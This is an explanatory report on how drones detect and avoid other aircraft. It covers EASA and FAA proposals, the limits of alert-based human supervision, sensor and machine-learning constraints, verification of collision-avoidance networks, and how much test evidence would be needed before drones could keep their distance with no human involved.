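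The present system produces few flights of this kind. In an EASA survey of 11 countries, 496 of 2,486 active authorizations covered flights beyond visual line of sight, and operators or authorities reported that only 89 of these were economically viable. The figures are from Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category*, an article on a 2026 proposal to simplify U-space, Europe's traffic management system for drones.

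In full U-space, operators resolve conflicts between planned flights before takeoff. The lighter version would drop that step where there are few drones, and operators would respond to traffic information during the flight instead. It would apply only in low, uncontrolled airspace away from cities and complex places such as ports. EASA suggests a larger well-clear volume around the drones to give operators enough time to prevent a collision. Comments were due by July 12, 2026.

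The size of that volume depends on how quickly a supervisor can respond. An aircraft flying at 120 knots covers two nautical miles in a minute. If the supervisor takes 36 seconds to get to an alert, then 15 seconds to send a command, and the link adds two seconds, the aircraft has come 1.8 nautical miles closer before the drone reacts. A volume large enough when a pilot oversees one drone could be too small when the same pilot oversees 20.

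The table compares what a person can do during an avoidance maneuver. The entries on Part 108 and U-space light are based on proposals.

| Framework | Who is expected to avoid the traffic | What the person can do during the maneuver |
|---|---|---|
| Current US small-drone rules | Remote pilot, normally with one drone | Steer the drone |
| Part 108 | The drone, automatically | Send high-level commands |
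| EU "specific" category | Pilot in command, with any approved DAA system | Depends on the authorized procedures and equipment |
| U-space light | Operator, using traffic information | Depends on the control station, but with more time |
| EASA Level 3A | The AI-based system | Override selected decisions after an alert |

A Part 108 coordinator could have the same limited role EASA describes at Level 3A even if the drone had no learned component and therefore no AI level.

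### Whether alerts are enough

The best argument for alert-based supervision is that a person contributes little in the last seconds of an encounter. In NASA's air taxi simulation, aircraft lost well clear about equally often whether pilots or the automation flew the resolution advisories. A supervisor can still prevent many dangerous encounters by grounding drones before a storm, closing a route when a rescue helicopter is due, or ending the flight of a drone with a faulty sensor. The supervisor has minutes to make these decisions and can make them for many aircraft.

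Supporters also see an advantage in formal roles. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the industry trade association AUVSI, argues that the two positions in Part 108 make it clear who is accountable. Part 108 would also make the operating company responsible, which is fairer than blaming a lone pilot for a decision that software made.

However, clear accountability doesn't give anyone the ability to act. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA as calling the operations supervisor "the final authority" on the safe operation of all the company's drones, but the supervisor doesn't deal with the aircraft directly. The coordinator does, but might have only high-level commands. If a drone turns into the path of a light aircraft, the supervisor is responsible even though the coordinator has the controls, and they may not have had time to notice.

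The air taxi results are also evidence against relying on alerts. The pilots who stopped automatic descents could see terrain that was missing from the software's data, so the software could not have alerted them. A supervisor with 20 drones would have missed the danger. Adding terrain data is a better remedy than adding a supervisor, but adding data works only for hazards that the designers have thought of.

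The other obstacle is time. A supervisor who is free when the alert arrives needs about 17 seconds, including the radio link, to get a command to the drone. With 25 to 35 seconds of warning, that leaves 8 to 18 seconds for the maneuver. If the supervisor is busy with another alert, the command takes an average of 53 seconds, by which time the encounter is over. An alert two minutes ahead would leave time to maneuver, but it requires long-range sensors or traffic that broadcasts its position.

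Alert-based supervision can therefore be adequate for managing a fleet, provided that the company's safety case assumes nobody will intervene to prevent collisions that develop within half a minute. A company that wants to count human intervention as a safeguard should have to demonstrate that it works with a full fleet, a problem affecting several drones and several alerts at once, by measuring how many drones receive a useful command in time.

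## What separation without a human would require

A supervisor who waits for alerts can rarely change what happens in the last half-minute of an encounter. At Level 3B, there is no supervisor. From takeoff to landing, the aircraft keeps its distance from all other traffic, and nobody can check, stop or replace its maneuvers. People still plan the flights, maintain the aircraft and perhaps run a traffic service.

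An aircraft that maintains separation without a human has to perform both DAA functions, remaining well clear and avoiding collisions. *Conflict Detection, Resolution, and Collision Avoidance for Decentralized UAV Autonomy*, the 2026 survey, connects this to "free flight", an older idea in which each aircraft plans its own path and keeps itself separated from others. Free flight is attractive for crowded low-altitude airspace, where one control center might not be able to communicate with every aircraft quickly enough.

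### How Level 3B differs from a lost link

A drone that has lost its link also avoids traffic without human control, but it had a pilot before the failure and may have one again. It follows a procedure that other people know. In the simulation near Rotterdam, the drone signaled the failure by transponder and flew to a planned holding point while its pilot telephoned the controller.

A Level 3B drone has no human to wait for, so it must decide whether to continue a delivery when a sensor is failing and what to do if its first avoidance maneuver doesn't work.

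Level 3B also requires much stronger evidence. Suppose an avoidance system fails in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the link is down for 30 seconds in each flight hour, or 1/120 of the time. If outages and encounters are independent, the system fails with no pilot in reach once in 120,000 encounters, compared with once in 1,000 when there is no pilot at all. If pilots with a working link would have caught most of its failures, a system that is good enough for lost links may therefore be far too unreliable for Level 3B.

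### Detecting aircraft that broadcast nothing

An aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B is easy to detect, but the broadcast may be false. Current ADS-B equipment typically has no encryption or authentication, so an attacker can broadcast the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist. Without a remote pilot who might doubt such a target, a Level 3B drone has to check whether the message is genuine. The survey describes work by Leonardi and colleagues, who recognized genuine transmitters by peculiarities in their radio signals. They reported detection rates of up to 85 percent with low-cost receivers.

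Gliders and other aircraft without transponders send nothing to test, so the drone needs sensors of its own. The table follows the 2026 survey.

| Sensor | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Detects aircraft several kilometers away, day or night | Clutter, rain, and small or slow targets |
| Ordinary camera | Measures direction precisely | Glare, fog, rain and changing light |
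| Thermal camera | Works in the dark | Coarser image, and needs a temperature difference |
| Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | Locates objects in three dimensions | Cost, bad weather, and the short range of small units |

Cameras have trouble detecting the aircraft that matter most, those on a collision course. When two aircraft fly straight toward a collision, each stays at the same bearing as seen from the other, so its image barely moves, and software that looks for movement between successive images can miss a head-on intruder. The software can look for growth in the image instead, but the growth is hard to detect until late in the approach. At a steady closing speed, an intruder's image doubles in size between 2 kilometers and 1 kilometer away, and by then half the time that was left before the collision has passed.

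A wider view also shortens the range at which a camera can detect aircraft. Suppose a camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. A light aircraft with a 10-meter wingspan covers about 19 of them at 2 kilometers. Widening the view to 120 degrees, to catch traffic from the sides, reduces that to about 10.

Learned detectors often outperform hand-written ones in cluttered scenes, but they don't remove these limits. Arsenos and colleagues detected other drones at distances of up to 145 meters. Two drones approaching each other at 20 meters per second each would close that distance in 3.6 seconds. Crewed aircraft are visible from farther away because they are larger, but they are usually faster too.

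Detectors also depend on their training images. One of the largest public collections, the Airborne Object Tracking dataset, has 5.9 million images with more than 3.3 million labeled objects. Near-collisions are hard to film in large numbers, so developers add artificial images. People sometimes mislabel distant objects, and a detector trained on wrong labels can become overconfident.

Combining sensors helps, though the designer has to choose which error to reduce. If radar and camera each detect 95 percent of intruders independently, a drone that reacts to either will miss only 0.25 percent, but it will also react to the false alarms of both. If it reacts only when both detect something, it will have few false alarms but miss almost 10 percent of intruders.

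Better sensors might help more than a better neural network. ASSURE, a research alliance on the safety of unmanned aircraft, emphasizes that detection range, field of view, false alarms and equipment weight often determine how well a drone avoids aircraft that broadcast nothing. In human-in-the-loop tests of ACAS Xu, losses of well clear were more common with such aircraft, mainly because of the radar's limited range. The survey concludes that no single technology can currently provide accurate and continuous information on all traffic.

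### Choosing a maneuver among several aircraft

Conventional alerting software usually assesses intruders separately and then ranks them by urgency. This works well with one or two intruders. In dense traffic, the most urgent intruder can change from moment to moment, and the alert changes with it. The ranking can also hide that a turn away from one intruder leads toward another.

Researchers have turned to reinforcement learning for such cases. A program, called an agent, flies many simulated encounters and receives rewards for progress and penalties for coming too close. The 2026 survey describes several designs:

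- Ribeiro and colleagues trained an agent to choose changes of heading and speed. They gave it a head start with values from a geometric rule, and later trained an agent to tune that rule for varying numbers of intruders.
- Brittain and colleagues trained agents for air taxi corridors. An "attention" network condenses information about any number of intruders into a summary of fixed length and gives more weight to those that matter most.
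- Wang and colleagues gave each action two scores, one for reaching the destination and one for safety. They also tested the agent with inputs that an attacker had falsified.
- Tran and colleagues rewarded an agent for solving conflicts the way an air traffic controller would.

The rewards determine how much risk an agent accepts, much as the penalties do in ACAS X. If an agent loses too many points for a detour compared with a near mid-air collision (NMAC), it will accept a small risk of an NMAC to save time.

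The evidence for these agents comes mainly from simulations, often with simplified sensors, communication and traffic. Research groups use different simulators and scenarios, which makes their agents hard to compare. Projects such as AAM-Gym offer shared test environments to make comparison easier.

Mixed fleets add another difficulty, because an agent trained among copies of itself may rely on other aircraft maneuvering as it does. If another company's drones turn the other way, two agents that each performed well alone could keep turning into each other's path. ACAS X prevents this by exchanging coordination messages, which an aircraft without a transponder can't do.

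ACAS X already handles several intruders without machine learning, by selecting the maneuver whose worst case is least bad. The argument for learned methods is that they may cope better with dense and unpredictable traffic. According to the survey, their results so far are indicative but don't show that they are ready for operation.

### Recognizing unfamiliar conditions

EASA asks companies to describe a system's operating conditions at two scales. The operational domain covers the whole system and might specify daylight flights below 400 feet. The operational design domain (ODD) sets out more detailed conditions for the learned component, such as image brightness or the size of an intruder in pixels.

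EASA sets objectives for these descriptions but doesn't prescribe a method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one and applies it to a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks. The paper's ODD is more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. It includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range, because a detector trained on a thousand clear days and one hazy day will have learned little about haze.

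A detector might work either in haze or with the sun low on the horizon but fail when both occur together, so checking each limit separately isn't enough. EASA therefore wants the ranges to reflect how the limit for one parameter can depend on the value of another.

No list of parameters covers every unexpected situation. A camera may pick up a kite, a balloon or a new type of drone, and a neural network can misclassify it with high confidence. The system therefore needs a monitor that checks for signs of trouble, such as unstable tracks, conflicting sensor data or low confidence in an output. Confidence is the least reliable of these signs because it comes from the same network that made the mistake.

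A monitor that gives too many false alarms makes the drone useless. If it checks conditions once a minute and wrongly reports a problem in 1 percent of checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a one-hour flight is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. The designer could require the problem to persist for several checks before raising an alarm, but a drone with a short-range sensor may have only 13 seconds for an entire encounter.

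When a human is present, the system can respond to such a problem with an alert, but a Level 3B drone has to act on its own. It can switch to simpler conventional software, keep larger distances, or restrict itself to maneuvers that are safe even if the intruder behaves badly. None of these helps if the detector has missed the intruder, so the fallback needs a sensor that still works. Landing is not always safe either, because the drone may descend into other traffic.

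Conditions can also change slowly after approval. New kinds of aircraft appear, lenses age and companies enter new regions. EASA suggests that authorities ask how a company will detect declining performance and changes in its data after the system enters service. At Level 3B, no pilot would notice the drone reacting a little later each month, so the company would have to find the growing delay in its records.

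### Why EASA excludes learned components from the most critical functions

Learning assurance is EASA's approach to assuring software whose behavior comes from data. It covers all the planned work done to show, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must perform as required, generalize to situations it hasn't seen, and remain robust when its inputs vary.

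Ordinary aviation development follows a V-shape, with requirements on the way down and the matching tests on the way up. EASA extended the V to a W by adding steps for the data, the training and the verification of the trained model. The developer then puts the model on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, because a model that worked on a large computer may behave differently on a small one.

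Assurance levels reflect the severity of a failure's effects, with A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. EASA initially excludes learned components from levels A and B because methods for meeting some of its hardest objectives at those levels are not yet available. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

This limit matters especially for collision avoidance. If a learned detector only helps a remote pilot, the pilot or a controller may catch its mistakes, and a safety assessment might place it at level C. If a drone relies on the same detector alone to avoid an airliner, failing to detect the airliner can be catastrophic. Removing the human therefore tends to raise the assurance level a component needs, sometimes above what EASA accepts.

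Companies can't easily get around the limit by adding a backup. Aviation practice often allows a component to have a lower assurance level if an independent component would catch its failures, but Issue 02 doesn't allow this reduction for items inside a learned component.

In a more promising design, a neural network could plan early detours while a conventional system with its own sensors handles collision avoidance, the last safeguard. Werner and colleagues also describe a "Safety Net" for ACAS X, a hybrid design that uses neural networks to save memory while ensuring that the compressed data are correct.

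In Proposed Issue 03, EASA extends its guidance to Level 3 without clearly lifting the limit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft would allow a one-step reduction in assurance level for a system shown to make operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge whether a system meets that condition, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures.

Even if EASA kept refusing learned components at levels A and B, this reduction could move a function from B to C, where a learned component would be allowed. A drone that avoids traffic better than remote pilots do might qualify, but the reduction would probably not help a function at level A. This account is also secondhand and describes a draft.

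NPA 2025-07 is even less useful for a Level 3B system because it covers AI only up to Level 2. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out systems that continue to learn in service.

Industry standards may fill some of the gaps. Werner and colleagues expected the first version of ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and US process for approving AI in safety-related products, in 2026. The draft of Issue 03 reportedly also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather real-world data. While a pilot flies a drone, its avoidance software could record the maneuvers it would have made. This would expose the software to real traffic at little risk, but it couldn't show how other aircraft would have responded to those maneuvers.

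### What a proof about a neural network covers

A mathematical proof can cover every input to a network within a range, while tests check only particular inputs. In 2017, researchers at Stanford introduced Reluplex, a tool for producing such proofs, and used it on prototype networks that imitate the ACAS Xu tables. One property they checked was that a network doesn't advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

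Each unit in these networks outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Once the units that output zero are specified, the network becomes a set of linear equations, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex leaves most units undecided and examines both cases for a unit only where the answer depends on it. It produces either a proof that the property holds or an input that violates it. ReluVal, a later tool, calculates upper and lower bounds on the outputs for a range of inputs and splits the range when the bounds are too loose.

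A proof about single advisories can't rule out a collision, because a collision results from a series of advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore combined tools for such proofs with reachability analysis, which calculates every situation an encounter can lead to. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and found all the advisories the network could give in each one. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next and repeated the process. If no chain of cells ends in an NMAC, the system is safe within the model. The method worked for simplified vertical and horizontal systems inspired by ACAS X.

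Bak and Tran later applied a similar analysis to the networks from the early ACAS Xu prototype and found encounters that end in NMACs. They assumed perfect sensors, ideal flight behavior, a pilot who responds instantly and an intruder who flies straight, all of which favor the system. The result applies to the prototype networks, not to the tables in ACAS Xu. But these failures occurred even with an instant response, so a Level 3B drone would not have prevented them by removing the human delay.

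| Subject of the proof | What it can establish | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Every input in a range gives an acceptable advisory | The inputs are correct and the list of properties is complete |
| Network and flight model | No encounter in a defined set ends in an NMAC | The sensors, aircraft and intruder behave as modeled |
| Whole aircraft | No complete proof exists | Nothing, but the evidence has to combine proofs, tests, simulation and flight records |

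Even a perfect proof that the network behaves correctly would not help a drone whose camera has missed a glider. The proof could still be useful as one part of a safety case, because engineers could then look for failures elsewhere. Proofs are most practical for small networks with a few numerical inputs. A camera network receives millions of pixel values, and nobody can write a formula that covers every image containing an aircraft.

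### Whether the test data match the conditions

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, examined the data from earlier tests of HCAS and VCAS. These are simplified neural network versions of ACAS X that give horizontal and vertical advisories, respectively.

The data consisted of 1.97 million rows from simulated encounters. Each encounter began about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and the aircraft automatically followed its advisory at about 30 seconds. The DLR team divided the range of each ODD parameter into 100 bins, or 20 for intruder speed, and set two conditions. Every bin had to contain data, and the distribution had to be close to a target distribution. They measured closeness in two ways:

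D = Σ P · ln(P/Q)

V = √(Σ (Q − P)²/P)

Here P is the share of data that a bin should contain, and Q is the share it does contain. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is especially sensitive to bins that are almost empty. V is a version of Cramér's V, which summarizes the overall difference. Both D and V are zero when P and Q match in every bin. If four bins should each hold 25 percent of the data but instead hold 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, D is about 0.05 and V is about 0.35. The team required D below 0.15 and V below 0.20.

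| System and parameter | Bins with data | D | V, as published | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 | No |
| VCAS: own climb or descent rate | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 | No |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | Yes |
| HCAS: distance | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 | Yes |
| HCAS: bearing of the intruder | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 | No |
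| HCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 | No |
| HCAS: intruder speed | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 | Yes |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 | Yes |

Half of the parameters failed. Altitude failed even though its data covered almost 93 percent of the permitted range, because most of the data lay within 500 feet of the aircraft's own altitude and the target was much broader.

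The published values of V look too small for the stated formula. For small differences, D is about half of V squared, so a D of 0.0236 for distance suggests a V of roughly 0.2, ten times the value in the table. The same factor appears for time to closest approach in HCAS. The team may also have divided by the number of bins minus one, which would explain the factor because the square root of 99 is almost ten. With the stated formula, the four failures would remain, and distance and intruder speed would probably fail too.

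Stefani and colleagues also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, which EASA suggests for this purpose. The test rejected the fit for every parameter, even time to closest approach, which fits almost perfectly. With so much data, even a negligible difference is statistically significant.

The failures show that a company could not use these data to claim it had properly tested the whole ODD, but they don't show that the networks give bad advice. The DLR team hadn't collected the data for that purpose, and it chose the target distributions by expert judgment. Real conflicts may well cluster around small differences in altitude, in which case the target was wrong and the data were partly representative.

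The encounters were also simpler than the table suggests. The intruder never climbed or descended in the vertical tests, and the aircraft's own speed was always the same in the horizontal tests. The team left the previous advisory out of the ODD, although both networks use it as an input.

Checking one parameter at a time shows little about combinations. Six parameters with ten ranges each have a million combinations, but only 1,500 pairs of ranges from different parameters. EASA's guidance provides for testing every pair, though this can miss a failure that occurs only when three unusual conditions coincide. The DLR researchers address combinations in separate work.

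### How many encounters a company would need

Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that a drone's avoidance system fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company needs enough encounters to make that chance 5 percent or less when p is 0.00001:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,600

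It therefore needs about 300,000 encounters without a single failure. If one fails, the required total rises to about 474,000.

Flight tests can hardly provide the 300,000 encounters needed. If a drone meets another aircraft once in 100 flight hours, that many encounters would take 30 million hours, or 15 years for a fleet of 1,000 drones each flying 2,000 hours a year. A major software update could make much of that record irrelevant.

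The encounters also have to be independent and typical of the traffic the drone will meet. Even 300,000 encounters on clear days would provide little evidence of how well the system works in haze.

Simulation can produce 300,000 encounters quickly. Engineers build a statistical model of how aircraft move and approach each other, draw many encounters from it, and simulate each one with and without the avoidance system. They then calculate the risk ratio:

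Risk ratio = NMAC probability with the system / NMAC probability without it

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC without the system and 100 do with it. The risk ratio is 0.05, so the system removes 95 percent of the risk. Of the remaining 100 NMACs, perhaps 70 would have happened anyway and 30 happened only because the system maneuvered. Engineers should report these induced NMACs separately, because the risk ratio alone doesn't show the harm the system causes. The modeled TCAS results cited earlier correspond to risk ratios of about 0.13 when one aircraft has TCAS and 0.016 when both do.

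The risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 0.02 against intruders that fly straight and 0.40 against those that maneuver, and both kinds are equally dangerous without it. If 5 percent of intruders maneuver, the overall ratio is 0.039. If 20 percent do, it is 0.096, although the system hasn't changed. Estimating the overall ratio therefore requires representative encounter data.

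A risk ratio also doesn't measure how often encounters happen. A drone with a ratio of 0.05 in busy airspace may have more NMACs than one with 0.20 over empty farmland. And the simulation assumes the sensors fail in the ways the engineers have modeled.

Level 3B simplifies the simulation in one respect, because engineers no longer need to model the drone's remote pilot, whose response times and habits greatly changed the results in the work on ACAS Xu. They still have to model the pilot of the other aircraft, who may maneuver at the worst moment.

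Some engineers use simulation to search for failures instead of estimating how common they are. The 2026 survey reports that Lipkis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find likely near-collisions for a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Such a search can find weaknesses that random encounters rarely reveal, but if it finds nothing, the failure rate is still unknown.

### Who answers for a maneuver

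The US right-of-way rules place the duty to see and avoid on the people who operate aircraft. A drone can't hold a legal duty, so when no pilot is involved, the duty has to fall on the company that operates the drone. The proposed Part 108 would shift responsibility toward that company. The pilot of a crewed aircraft still has to look out for the drone, but may be unable to see something so small in time.

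Level 3B is harder to fit into European rules, which assume a pilot in command. EASA has not yet said who takes over the accountability that the end user keeps at Level 2.

Suppose a drone turns into the path of a glider. Several parties could be at fault:

- The manufacturer, if the detector missed a glider it should have recognized.
- The operating company, if it sent the drone into haze outside its approved conditions.
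- The maintenance firm, if it left a camera out of alignment.
- A traffic service, if it reported an aircraft in the wrong place and the drone turned to avoid it.

A law could make the operating company pay for the damage in all four cases and let it recover the money from the others. That would protect the glider pilot, but it wouldn't identify the decision that caused the accident. Somebody may have made that decision months earlier, when choosing training data or setting a visibility limit.

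Investigators would depend heavily on recorded data, since no remote pilot could tell them what the drone seemed to be doing. For a learned detector, the images would be important, because investigators can't tell from a log entry of "no traffic" whether the glider was invisible or the network failed to detect it.

### Whether to remove the human

Supporters of unsupervised separation can point to speed, lost links and scale. Speed is a good argument for automatic execution but a weak one for removing the human, because a pilot's ability to stop a maneuver does not delay an aircraft that starts it immediately. Lost links are a reason to build drones that can avoid traffic alone, but such drones can still have a pilot when the link works. Only scale requires fewer people, and that argument is mainly about cost, because the company would have to pay supervisors even though most flights would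 never need them.

Opponents can point to situations that the designers didn't foresee, like the descents toward terrain that NASA's air taxi pilots stopped. Better data can solve such a problem once somebody notices it. Without people watching, companies may discover these problems only through accidents or careful study of near misses.

The public may also object. In a 2011 survey by Tam, the vast majority of respondents would accept autonomous air transport of people only if a pilot on board could override the autopilot. The survey is old, and people may be more relaxed about parcel drones. But the people most at risk from those drones are in other aircraft and have not agreed to their use.

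If a company removed humans from the avoidance maneuver but kept a supervisor who could end flights after an alert, its system would be Level 3A. A Level 3B system would be easiest to introduce in airspace reserved for drones that all broadcast their positions, where they wouldn't normally have to detect a glider that isn't broadcasting its own.
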